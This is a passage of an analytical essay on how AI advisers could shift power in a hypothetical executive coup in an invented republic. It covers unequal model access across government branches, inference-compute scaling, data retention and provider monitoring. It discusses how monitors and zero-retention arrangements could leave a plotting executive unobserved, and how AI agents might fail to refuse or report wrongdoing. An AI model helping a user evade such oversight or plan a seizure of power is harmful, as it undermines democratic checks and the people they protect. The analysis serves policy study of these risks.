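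If the president of the invented republic used a system like Claude Gov to plan an executive coup, the company that supplied it might learn of the coup only from the news. The company could then refuse to supply its next model, but the president would already have received the advice.

A contract that allows "all lawful uses" would restrain him even less. His own lawyers would be the first to judge what was lawful, and the electoral code did contain the clause that let the interior minister postpone certification.

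The government's power has limits too. It can stop buying a product, block its sale or punish the company, but none of these makes an unwilling company build the adviser a president wants. The Defense Production Act might have done so, but Hegseth chose the designation instead. He also had the easier option of buying from another company. If several companies sell equally good advisers, a president needs only one that accepts his terms, so in effect he is bound only by the limits of the least demanding supplier.

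### Prudent staging or a few gatekeepers

The results so far support giving defenders a head start with Mythos. Some of the organisations with early access reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Access also widened quickly, from about 50 organisations in April to a process open to individual researchers by October. The head start was short, though, because open-weight models reached similar abilities in about five months.

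Critics object that a few executives and officials were choosing who could protect themselves. A hospital or a small country outside Glasswing needed to find flaws in its software as much as Microsoft did, but had no say in who joined. The June order strengthens this objection, because one official restricted the models in a confidential letter and then reopened one of them to a list that he could change at any time. Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants this done through a transparent and fair process set out in law. The October rules answer part of the criticism by setting out what applicants have to prove. But the company still judges its own decisions, and anyone planning to seize power would have a strong reason to pressure the few people who control access.

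The government cited the risk of hacking to justify the June restrictions, so they are only indirect evidence about political advice. The restrictions normally give approved partners little advantage in political strategy, because paying customers can use the same underlying model with different safeguards. But from 26 June until Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the government's own agencies and some large companies had clearance to use that model, while parties and newspapers without approval had to rely on a weaker one. Nobody seems to have intended this as a political advantage, and it probably made no difference in a quiet month, but a gap of a few days could matter a great deal during a disputed election.

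Anthropic's way of staging access to Mythos would be much harder to apply to a strategic adviser. A company can usually identify the defenders of a piece of software, because someone owns it and is responsible for repairing it. In the invented republic, the president says he is defending the election against fraud, and the coalition says it is defending the result against him. A company that gave "defenders" the first six months with its adviser would have to decide which of them was telling the truth.

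## Unequal access among the branches of a state and its opponents

In the United States, each branch of government chooses and pays for its own AI systems under its own rules. Parts of the executive have used some of the strongest models since the spring of 2026, while Congress and the courts mostly use chatbots and legal search tools. Parties and campaign groups have whatever they can afford.

### The executive and the armed forces

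The security agencies got good models early. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) quotes an official who said in April that all the intelligence agencies used Anthropic's products. The military used them in the war with Iran, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026), although by then the Pentagon had ordered its staff to remove them. Price is hardly an obstacle for federal agencies, since several AI companies offer them a year of access for $1 or less. It is unclear whether Congress gets the same deal. FedScoop looked into this for *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* but got no answer.

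The executive may also see new models first. An executive order encourages developers to submit powerful models for a 30-day government review before public release. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that this gives some parts of the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Staff given a model to review could also use it to plan, and a ten-day crisis like the one in the invented republic could begin and end within that period.

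But holding power has not guaranteed good access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect banks and power plants, had no access to Mythos Preview in April, while more than 40 companies and organisations did. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that CISA got the model in about the second week of June and still had no clear instructions from the White House a week later.

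Other agencies were worse off. According to Defense One's *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (2026), several agencies' chief information officers complained in June that the Office of the National Cyber Director had told them almost nothing about adopting Mythos. Some agencies could not get the model at all, and one source described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic. The company itself had briefed the officers in early May. Another source said that the office had sometimes lobbied for wider access, but doubted that access alone would achieve much, since an agency still has to check each flaw that Mythos finds and decide what to do about it. All the sources were anonymous, and some clearly had a grievance, but CISA's long wait makes their account more believable.

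This confusion would not necessarily hold back a president who was planning to seize power, because he needs a strategic adviser in his own office but not in, say, the agriculture ministry. Poor access across the civil service mainly weakens the officials who keep the state's systems secure.

### Congress

In March 2026 the Senate approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot for work with official data. The Senate's office software already included Copilot, and each employee can have a free licence for one of the other two. House staff can use all three and Anthropic's Claude, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reports that about half of the 6,000 Copilot licences the House bought in 2025 are now in use.

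The Senate's main restriction is that Copilot can use only the information that staff type or paste into it, and cannot search shared folders or email by itself. In September, *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that Senate offices still could not use the more capable systems at the centre of the debate on AI safety. These include agents such as Claude Code, according to *Senate AI Tools Approved With Agentic Systems Banned* (Chen, 2026). A Senate aide can therefore ask a chatbot about one decree, but cannot have an agent search a committee's files for everything the department has told the committee about the same power.

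Copilot in the House also will not write anything that criticises a politician or a party, so a staff member preparing to question a president's conduct as part of oversight may have to use something else.

Congressional staff also use AI tools other than the approved ones. House rules forbid them to put sensitive information about constituents into a chatbot or to let one finalise a bill. But most of the staff who spoke to The Washington Post did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case in which either chamber had punished someone for breaking them. One Republican aide had loaded years of contacts and text messages into his personal Claude account. Congress therefore has better tools than those it has approved, but an AI adviser that staff use without permission is harder to secure and cannot draw on official files.

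Fear of falling behind the executive partly explains this rapid adoption. People familiar with the House's operations thought that falling behind would make effective oversight impossible. The Library of Congress has asked for $5.4 million for an AI platform that would, among other things, help Congress's research service analyse legislative data. Without one, the acting librarian told a House subcommittee, "we will be left behind, as will Congress" (Bloomberg Government, *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says*, 2026).

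### The courts

Judges have been more cautious. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. Of those who replied, 38% had never used an AI tool in their work, and only 22% used one weekly or daily. One in five formally prohibited AI in their chambers. The judges preferred tools built into legal databases to general chatbots, and used them mostly for research.

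Only six of the replies came from courts of appeals, and the survey excluded the Supreme Court, so it provides little evidence about the judges who would make the final ruling on an emergency decree. Judges interested in AI may also have been more likely to answer.

In July 2025 the federal courts received interim guidance that warned against delegating decisions to AI and advised extreme caution in using it on novel legal questions, according to a letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025). An unprecedented decree would raise such questions, so a careful judge might use AI least when a ruling was most urgent. The guidance leaves much to local courts. A Texas judge, Xavier Rodriguez, says in MLex's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* that the 94 federal districts have "basically 94 independent IT departments".

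Money does not seem to be the main obstacle. The federal judiciary has a budget of about $9.2 billion for 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). But the courts have more urgent computing problems than choosing an AI adviser. They are asking for $10 million for a new case management system after several cyberattacks, and $49.7 million to finish a security and modernisation programme (Bloomberg Law, *Courts Seek More Funds to Defend Federal Judges From Threats*). Foreign hackers have targeted sealed documents, which is a good reason to be slow to connect an AI agent to court files.

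### Opposition parties and civil society

Much less is known about what parties and campaign groups use. An opposition party cannot freely use its legislators' tools. The U.S. Senate's *Internet Services and Technology Resources Usage Rules* prohibit using Senate technology for campaigning or fundraising, except for certain authorised devices. The party must buy its own AI adviser for an election, though it can choose a better public model than the Senate allows.

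Lawyers are the outsiders whose advice matters most in a dispute over a decree, and they have taken up AI quickly. State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys’ AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reports a survey in which the share of Texas lawyers who use AI rose from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026. A similar share of federal judges have ever used AI at work, but many of them use it rarely. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges* (2026) also describes the courts as behind lawyers in using AI.

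Small organisations may gain the most from cheap public models because they have the least expertise. Amber Hulse, a state senator in South Dakota, where legislators have no full-time staff, uses AI for policy research, speeches and drafting bills. A campaign group with two lawyers is in a similar position.

But such a group depends on a commercial provider that has larger customers. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies, partly because officials doubted that the company had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without degrading the government's own use (The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*). Anthropic nevertheless announced an even larger expansion in June. But if computing power ran short during a political crisis, a government could again ask for priority.

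### An emergency decree, hour by hour

Even if every institution had the same model, a court would still have to wait until someone with the right to sue did so, and a legislature would need a majority to act. The executive could move first, using information that nobody else has.

Suppose the interior minister of the invented republic postpones certification in two provinces at 6 p.m. on a Friday, citing a secret police report about disorder. An election-monitoring group wants to challenge the decree in the constitutional court, which is closed until 9 a.m. on Tuesday. The court works every day once it has a case. The times in the table are invented, and "with AI" means everyone uses the same model.

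| Step | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| President's staff study the law and draft the decree in secret | 10 days | 1 day |
| Minister signs, and officials receive their orders | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Group analyses the decree and drafts a petition | 60 hours | 3 hours |
| Group finds voters with a right to sue and takes their statements | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Government replies to the petition | 2 days | 2 days |
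| Judges hear the case | 1 day | 1 day |
| Judges check the law, vote and write the ruling | 4 days | 1 day |

The president gains the most time. His side needs just over one day instead of just over ten, and nearly all of that time passes before anyone else knows there is a decree to analyse. He can therefore react to an opportunity, such as a riot on Thursday, that would once have ended before his lawyers were ready.

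The group's adviser finishes the petition by 9 p.m. on Friday, and the statements are ready by Saturday night. But the court is closed until Tuesday morning, so the group files no sooner than it would have without AI. The court's own adviser brings the ruling forward by three days.

A duty judge who accepted urgent cases at weekends would change the result. The next table shows how long the decree stays in force before the court rules.

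| | Group and court without AI | Group and court with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Court closed until Tuesday | 10 days 15 hours | 7 days 15 hours |
| Duty judge at weekends | 10 days 12 hours | 5 days 3 hours |

Without AI, the duty judge saves only three hours, because the group has nothing to file before Tuesday at 6 a.m. AI alone saves three days, and the two together save five and a half. An institution gains much more from faster analysis if it has also removed its procedural delays, and vice versa.

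Some of the remaining delay has a purpose. The government's two days give it a chance to show that the disorder is real, and the hearing lets the judges question both sides. AI can make a hearing more productive. Magistrate Judge Anthony Porcelli of Florida, for example, recently used an AI tool during one to research a question that had just come up. If the law allowed it and the judges were willing to act on incomplete evidence, the court could also suspend the decree before hearing the full case, which would save more time than any adviser could.

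The secret police report is a harder obstacle for the group. Its adviser can show that the clause requires public disorder, but cannot tell whether the report describes any. The president's adviser can read the report and advise him on how much of it to disclose. Only the court can order him to hand it over, and he may contest that order too.

Parliament could act faster than the court, as South Korea's did against martial law. In the invented republic, an adviser could draft a repeal in minutes and predict who would vote for it. The coalition would still lose the vote if the smallest party had already made its deal with the president.

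Even after a win in court, the outcome depends on whether the officials who received the minister's orders obey the ruling, and judges have few people of their own to enforce it. In the United States, the executive also provides much of the judges' protection, since most court security funding goes to the Marshals Service, an agency of the Justice Department.

The American reaction to the June order on Anthropic's models shows similar delays. *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to ask what its policy was, 52 days after the order and more than a month after the commerce secretary had withdrawn it. Their letter, published as *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), calls the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable",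 and a chatbot could have drafted it in a minute. Members of the House had written within six days, but even an early letter does not oblige the executive to change anything.

### Whether existing oversight is enough

Forethought argues that checks on the government's use of AI are already weak and that AI could weaken them further. Its main concern is the military, intelligence, surveillance and law enforcement, where the state has unique powers.

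It first argues that government contracts often require "zero data retention", which means the AI company keeps no record of the customer's questions or the model's answers that it could check for signs of a plot. Legislators could question the government instead, but they often lack access to secret work and the technical staff to understand it.

Forethought says the South Korean commanders who refused orders in 2024 probably prevented something worse, and warns that nobody would be left to refuse if AI systems replaced officials and soldiers. On 80,000 Hours, Hadshar adds that AI systems may have no good way to report wrongdoing as a human official might. Forethought also notes that training a model to do what its user wants would not help if the user were staging the coup.

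This last part of the argument is about the future, because in 2026 a person still signed the decrees and other people carried them out. The points about secrecy and capacity already apply.

A defender of the present system could argue that a good deal of oversight already exists. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* describes federal guidance on risk assessments, inventories of agencies' AI systems and ways for people to challenge decisions. Congress must pass a defence bill every year, and Senate Democrats planned to use the 2026 bill to limit military AI. A federal court ruled against the government in its dispute with Anthropic. Forethought itself gives some grounds for optimism, including that a Congress controlled by the president's opponents has more reason to investigate him. It accepts that new rules could slow the government's adoption of AI and leave a democracy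 weaker against foreign rivals.

These checks work best on activities that the executive admits to, and a lack of cooperation can limit them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates the executive on behalf of Congress, recently spent 18 months examining how the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, had used data at six agencies. Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*, reported that four agencies gave incomplete information and two did not engage with the audit. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Agencies withheld records needed to verify DOGE data safeguards, GAO says*, reported that two agencies disputed the GAO's authority to investigate, and that the GAO could not establish how much access the team had or whether it had followed security rules.

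The audit is direct evidence against the claim that existing oversight suffices, because the GAO had the staff and the time but still could not answer its main questions. An AI system that read documents faster would not have given the GAO the records it was missing. However, the audit concerned data rather than political advice, and withholding records does not prove that anyone misused them.

Information about the government's dealings with AI may become harder to get. In November the White House issued an order governing federal contractors' communications with Congress (Cordell, 2026, *White House Order Targets Contractors Facing Congressional Inquiries*). Those contractors include AI companies, so the order could affect what they tell legislators about how agencies use their models. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August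 that many details of the government's new process for dealing with advanced AI were confidential.

AI could make oversight easier in one respect, because an AI system can record its reasoning automatically. Forethought points out that other AI systems could then search those records for signs of abuse. An investigator might learn more from the records than from aides' memories of a discussion. In the invented republic, the president's exchanges with his AI adviser would be the best evidence of his real reason for postponing certification, but if the provider had agreed to keep no data, his own office would have the only copy.

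## Unequal results from the same model

Even if the president and the coalition in the invented republic use the same public model, the president can get better advice from it. He can buy more inference compute for each question, and his office can connect the model to government files and to officials who will carry out its plans. Researchers have measured the effect of inference compute fairly well, but mostly on programming, mathematics and hacking.

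### How extra computing power improves an answer

A language model reads and writes text in tokens (words or parts of words), and using more tokens costs more. With a larger budget, the president could let the model reason longer, so it can check its first idea and try another. He could have it answer the same question many times and keep the best answer. He could also run many copies as a team, with some reading the electoral code, others working out what each party leader wants, and others looking for flaws in the plan.

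*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with token budgets roughly 10 to 1,000 times the usual size. The larger budgets substantially improved scores in hacking, mathematics and expert knowledge. Splitting a budget among separate attempts helped most on self-contained questions and least on tasks where each step changes the situation for the next, such as repairing a program. Many copies of a model could probably share a search for legal loopholes, but a ten-day campaign to hold a coalition together may need one long line of reasoning.

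A small token budget can make a model fail a long task outright. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model with a budget below 30 million tokens completed the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network.

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Toby Ord compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can reason at length, with the older model he assumes Anthropic built it from. The newer model scored 34 percentage points higher on a set of hard maths problems, and 28 of those points came from using up to 30 times as many tokens. On two other benchmarks, longer reasoning accounted for 63% and 92% of the gain. A user who could afford only short reasoning would have missed most of that improvement, though both models are now old and other companies' models may differ.

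A single benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to the advice a particular user gets. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Noam Brown proposes evaluating models by curves of performance against compute. Even with such a curve, the coalition would have to guess how much compute the president was using, because his budget could be secret.

### Better answers for richer users

Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) that once answers improve with spending, richer users can buy better ones. People had become used to paying about a dollar a day for the same quality of AI help as everyone else, which he compares to Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coca-Cola as the poorest American. But OpenAI was already charging ten times as much for access to the version that used the most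 inference compute.

Ord also expects open-weight models to matter less, because their users still have to pay for the chips that run them, as would a thief who stole a model's parameters. A small party in the invented republic could download an excellent model for free but be unable to run it at full strength. In a later version of the argument, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord expects open-weight models to become only "somewhat" less important.

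Long answers also make a government more likely to demand priority in a crisis. If each answer takes 100 times the compute, the same chips can serve only a hundredth as many requests at once.

Inference compute also creates a problem for laws that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, such as 10²⁵ operations in the EU's AI Act. Ord suggests, as a rule of thumb, that multiplying inference compute by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying training compute by five. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute might then perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶. A law with a 10²⁵ threshold would not cover that model, however much the president spent on running it.

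Ord acknowledged a large limit on this. With many of the methods available in early 2025, performance reached a point where more inference compute no longer improved it.

### Scaling that stops at the training budget, and scaling that continues

*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman 2026), an essay for Forethought, explains why some models reach such a plateau and others do not. Suppose a company trains a model on tasks that each allow at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning. The model may improve with longer reasoning up to that limit and then stop, so that a million tokens give no better answer than 100,000. Tillman thinks the earliest reasoning models worked like this. Alternatively, the model may keep improving far beyond that limit, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation".

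He measures from a level of compute N, chosen so that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that used no more than N each. This keeps a single task that used unusually large amounts of compute from distorting the comparison. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which extra compute stops helping. The slope is the improvement beyond N divided by the improvement the earlier trend would have predicted. A slope of 1 means the trend continues unchanged, and a slope of 0.5 means the model gains half as much as predicted.

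If the coalition can afford to spend N on each question and the model has no compute extrapolation, the president gains nothing by spending more on an answer. If answers keep improving up to 1,000 times N, he can buy better ones than the coalition can afford.

Game-playing systems have for years played better when given more time to think than they had in training. The Go program AlphaGo Zero had about 0.4 seconds per move in training but used about a minute in a tournament, and played better. For language models, Tillman's clearest evidence is the Markovian Thinker experiment of 2025, in which researchers trained a small model on competition mathematics in two ways. One version could write 24,000 tokens of reasoning without interruption. The other wrote 8,000 tokens, kept only the last 4,000, and continued from those, for at most five rounds and the same total of 24,000 tokens. It may have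 learned to put whatever it still needed in those last 4,000 tokens.

On problems from a 2025 competition, the uninterrupted version levelled off at about 30% correct once it reached its training limit. The version that worked in chunks reached about 35% with 128,000 tokens, and its score was still rising when the test ended. The researchers estimate that training a model to reason for 96,000 tokens on average would take 27 months on one H100 chip if the model reasons without interruption, and 7 months if it reasons in chunks.

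The experiment shows that a model can keep improving at five times its training limit, but the extra reasoning raised the score by only about five points. The test was also in a subject where every answer is right or wrong. Tillman has weaker evidence about the leading commercial models, because their developers do not publish how much compute each training task used. He thinks they began to achieve compute extrapolation around the end of 2025 with the help of "compaction", in which a model running out of room summarises its work and continues from the summary. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was still improving its reconstruction of a piece of software at the end of a billion-token budget, whereas earlier versions tended to hallucinate deadlines. But testers found that compaction did not enable OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to complete longer tasks.

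Teams of agents may further improve the best results a model can produce. Tillman mentions about 10,000 OpenAI agents that worked together on a famous problem about the motion of fluids, but he considers his evidence on this point weak.

### What a hundredfold budget could buy

Tillman also reports that Ord used AISI's data to compare what a model gains from more tokens with what a person gains from more time. Claude Opus 4.5 needed about 370 times as many tokens to improve as much as a person does by thinking for ten times as long. Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later, needed about 46 times as many. Both figures have large error bars.

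To turn them into an advantage over a rival, suppose that the relationship is a power law, so that every tenfold increase in the budget has the same proportional effect. If one side's budget is R times the other's, and k is the increase in tokens that matches ten times more human thinking, the larger budget is worth h times more human thinking time:

h = R^(1/log₁₀ k)

For Opus 4.5, k is 370 and the exponent is about 0.39. For Opus 4.6, k is 46 and the exponent is about 0.60.

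| President's budget compared with the coalition's | Extra thinking time, Opus 4.5 | Extra thinking time, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 times | 4 times |
| 100 times | 6 times | 16 times |
| 1,000 times | 15 times | 64 times |

If both sides used Opus 4.5, a president with 100 times the coalition's budget would gain as much as a human adviser would from having 6 days instead of one. If both used Opus 4.6, the gain would be equivalent to having 16 days instead of one. The newer model gives both sides better advice, but it also increases the advantage of the larger budget.

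AISI's published figures allow a rough check. When AISI raised one recent model's budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task it could complete 80% of the time rose from about 40 minutes of human work to about four hours. At that rate, a task ten times as long needs about 47 times as many tokens, which is very close to Ord's figure for Opus 4.6. For the best models, AISI reports a rise from roughly two hours to 14 over the same range. At that rate, a task ten times as long needs about 35 times as many tokens, and a model with a hundred times the budget could complete tasks about 20 times as long.

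All of AISI's estimates in this check come from narrow hacking tasks, in which a model must find a hidden piece of text. They also cover only a twentyfold range of budgets, so the last two rows of the table rest on the assumption that the trend continues well beyond that range.

### Why politics may reward extra compute less

In AISI's hacking tests, finding the hidden text showed that the model had succeeded, and the testers confirmed it. Nobody can tell the president on Friday evening whether his plan to split the coalition will work. AISI suspects that extra compute helps less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. On HealthBench, a benchmark that scores medical advice against criteria written by doctors, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Political advice is probably more like medical advice than hacking in this respect, because an adviser usually has to make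 a recommendation before anyone can test it.

The problem is clearest when a model makes many attempts and somebody has to choose among them. Suppose one plan in ten is good, and a judge, either a person or another model, approves or rejects each plan. The president picks at random from the approved plans, or from all of them if the judge approves none. The table gives his chance of picking a good plan.

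| Judge | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 10% | 88% | Nearly 100% |
| Right about 95% of plans | 10% | 65% | 68% |
| Right about 80% of plans | 10% | 31% | 31% |
| Guesses | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With a judge who is right 80% of the time, the president gains nothing by going from 20 attempts to 1,000, because the extra attempts produce more good plans but also many more bad ones that the judge approves. A judge who was right 95% of the time would double his chance of success without using more computing power. A second opinion would also help, unless it came from another copy of the same model.

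Some political work is easier to check. A lawyer can confirm that a clause exists, that a deadline falls when the court is closed, or that three parties' seats add up to a majority. Extra compute should help the president most with these questions and least with predicting whether a general will obey him.

### Data, tools, staff and authority

Integration, the connection of a model to an organisation's data, tools, staff and authority to act, can improve advice where more reasoning cannot. Private data are the clearest example. In the earlier two-by-two game, the coalition tosses a coin to decide whether to prepare a court case or secure the smallest party, which limits the president to a 40% chance of success however well his adviser reasons. If his intelligence service can tell him how the coin landed, he can choose the better reply each time, which raises his chance to 55%. If the coalition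 suspects a leak, it does best to prepare the court case every time, but this only lowers his chance to 50%.

The coalition also has private data. Its leaders know which of their members are wavering, while the president can only estimate that. But the coalition cannot read police reports or the interior minister's correspondence.

Tools and authority give an AI adviser some of the feedback that political questions otherwise lack. If it can commission a poll overnight, or have a minister sound out a party leader, it can correct a bad forecast before the president commits himself. The president's authority also makes a good plan easier to carry out, because he can order officials to do it, while the coalition has to persuade a court or parliament.

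Staff have to judge the advice and reorganise their work around it. *My picture of the present in AI*, from 2026, estimates that AI tools made engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the organisations that know the models best, about 1.4 times as fast at the start of that year and about 1.6 times as fast some months later. The rise came partly from better models, and partly from better tools and staff who had learned to use them.

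Those engineers can do many tasks in a third to a tenth of the time, but their overall speed-up is only 1.6-fold. Suppose that AI cut some tasks to a fifth of their former time and left the rest unchanged. A 1.6-fold speed-up would mean that those tasks had once taken about 47% of the engineers' time. Even if AI then did them instantly, the engineers would be only about 1.9 times as fast as they were without AI. To go further, they would have to use AI in the rest of their work, however much compute they had. The 1.6 figure is an informed estimate of productivity. A president's office might also adapt more slowly than a company that builds the models.

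Adapting a small model to a specific job can make up for its size, as a result from November 2026 shows. *Training a Scalable Forecasting Agent (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published by Thinking Machines, describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained a small model to predict world events and gave it fast research tools. On 200 test questions, it was about as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 on a medium setting, at a fifteenth of the cost per forecast. Mantic then used it to make 100,000 forecasts of how 50 political and economic scenarios would affect large American companies. A party that trained a small model on its own canvassing records might get better forecasts of local results than a richer rival using a general model.

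An organisation with access to a model may not use it if the model isn't integrated into its work, as with the unused Copilot licences in the US House of Representatives. Integration may be easier for a small organisation than a large one. A party with a dozen employees might connect an agent to all its files in a day.

### The compute gap between the United States and China

The United States and China have had models of similar quality but very different amounts of computing power. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, predicted in spring 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year. It argued that this would matter less than it seemed, because the United States had roughly ten times as much compute. The prediction was premature, as the best Chinese models were still some months behind in late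 2026, but the argument about compute does not depend on it.

RAND compares chips with factory equipment. A company with one production line can make a flagship product, but a competitor with ten can make more of it, try more designs and spread its fixed costs. Training one excellent model takes only a fraction of a country's chips, and the rest determine how many copies of the model the country can run. If each copy is like a remote employee, a country with ten times the compute can employ about ten times as many, in fields from drug discovery to AI research.

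The exact ratio is uncertain. A chart in the same commentary gives the United States 77% of compute capacity and China 12%, a ratio of about six. In October 2026 Forethought put the ratio at about nine and argued that the real American advantage was this difference in compute rather than a lead of a few months in models. Anthropic also describes compute as the main thing holding back Chinese companies, and considers their models not far behind. Anthropic competes with those companies and supports the export controls that limit their chips, so it has an interest in the argument.

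Falling costs make it possible to compare a lead in compute with a lead in models. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a country that waits four months can get the same result for about half the cost. A country with a ninth of the compute would have to wait 11 to 16 months to make up the difference. By this rough measure, the American lead in compute is worth about three or four times a four-month lead in models.

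The comparison assumes that a country can make up for a weaker model by using more compute to run it, which works only up to a point. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* gives an example from a science benchmark. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match a model trained with ten times as much computation, which used about 111,000, a 14-fold difference. Beyond a certain number of tokens, though, extra inference stopped helping models from every period studied.

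A country competing economically needs AI for millions of jobs, whereas a party in a ten-day crisis needs good answers to perhaps a few dozen questions. RAND explains that China keeps up by concentrating its chips on a few important projects, and the coalition could likewise concentrate its computing on a few important questions. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, an analysis that uses 50 million tokens costs $250, and one that uses 100 times as many costs $25,000. A national party could pay the higher price for its most important decisions. A large compute advantage would make a difference if a president had the model follow every legislator, judge and garrison commander all year, because the party could not match that.

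### Falling prices and diminishing returns

Epoch AI made its cost estimate in reply to Ord's argument that inference would stay expensive. If costs keep falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, a party with a hundredth of the president's budget will be able to buy the best advice available to the president today in two to three years. Rivals with little compute also have more reason to economise. According to the think tank Brookings, Chinese companies have concentrated on making their models more efficient and cheaper to run, partly because American export controls limit their access to chips.

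Falling token prices alone do not close the gap, because the president can buy more tokens too. If his budget is 100 times the coalition's today and both budgets stay the same, he can still buy 100 times as many tokens next year. The coalition catches up only if extra tokens stop making much difference.

Gains from extra spending on AI often shrink as the spending rises. A note from METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, assumes that on most tasks today, AI agents' results level off sooner than people's as spending rises, though it says this could change. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, separates two reasons for using more tokens. One is that the job is longer. A job twice as long takes a model roughly twice as many tokens, just as it takes a person twice as long. The other is to get better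 results on the same job, which brings much smaller gains once the model has enough tokens to do it well. Redwood suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that even where answers are easy to check, a model might need eight times the compute to handle a task twice as long. At that rate, a hundred times the budget would cover tasks only 4.6 times as long, compared with 16 times on Ord's figures for Opus 4.6.

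Diminishing returns help the coalition most if it can afford the basic cost of each job. On the figures for Opus 4.6, raising the coalition's budget from a hundredth to a tenth of the president's would cut his advantage in human thinking time from 16 times to 4 times. A donor who paid for that increase would change the balance between the two sides far more than one who gave the same amount to the president.

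The poorer side also needs time. Tillman argues that being first can justify spending millions on a task that a later model could do for a tenth or a thousandth of the cost. In a ten-day election dispute, the coalition cannot wait for advice to become affordable. But it could do much of the work in advance by searching the electoral code for loopholes a year before the vote and repeating the search as models get cheaper. That would leave most of its computing budget for questions that arise only once the president issues his decree.

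## One provider advising rival sides

Suppose the president and the coalition in the invented republic both use the same company's public model. The company might reveal one side's plans to the other, or serve one side better. Its model might give the two sides such similar advice that each could predict the other's next move. It might also steer both sides to an outcome that neither would have chosen.

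### What the company can read

A model doesn't carry one customer's questions into another customer's conversation. The president's plans could reach the coalition only if the company trained the model on them, an employee or a hacker read them, or a court ordered the company to hand them over.

AI providers' business contracts largely rule out training on customers' data. In its *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic promises not to train models on a business customer's questions and answers, and to show them only to staff and advisers who need to know. A 2025 version of its terms for US government buyers also treats customers' content as confidential. OpenAI doesn't train on what business customers send through its API unless they opt in. But Anthropic's commercial terms don't stop it from serving a customer's rivals.

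The companies still store some text to look for misuse, and customers can choose among several arrangements.

| Arrangement | Storage | Who can read the text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's interface, by default | Up to 30 days, or longer in some cases | OpenAI, to enforce its policies |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | None by OpenAI, with narrow exceptions | The customer |
| Claude Fable 5.2, by default | 30 days | A few approved reviewers, usually after an automated flag |
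| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's own cloud account | The customer's staff |

Anthropic has required 30-day data retention for Fable, Mythos and any similar model since June 2026, because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* adds that reviewers cannot alter the log that records each time they open a conversation. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the retention requirement overrides any earlier promise to keep no data.

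Banks and other regulated customers found the rule hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a system in which automated monitors send warnings straight to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them. Until that system is ready, some customers can use Fable with zero retention, though Anthropic can withdraw this option, according to its *Covered Models*. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system that reports only the type and severity of suspected misuse to OpenAI.

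These systems would protect the coalition from a curious employee, but they would protect a president planning an executive coup just as well. If someone in his office were misusing the model, the warning would go to that same office. There might be no warning at all, since Anthropic mentions looking for cyberattacks, biological weapons and stolen passwords, and a plan to postpone certification involves none of these.

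A company that stores no text still has billing records and usage statistics. If the coalition's usage jumped tenfold on a Wednesday night, the company could guess that the coalition was about to file something.

### Warrants, subpoenas and privilege

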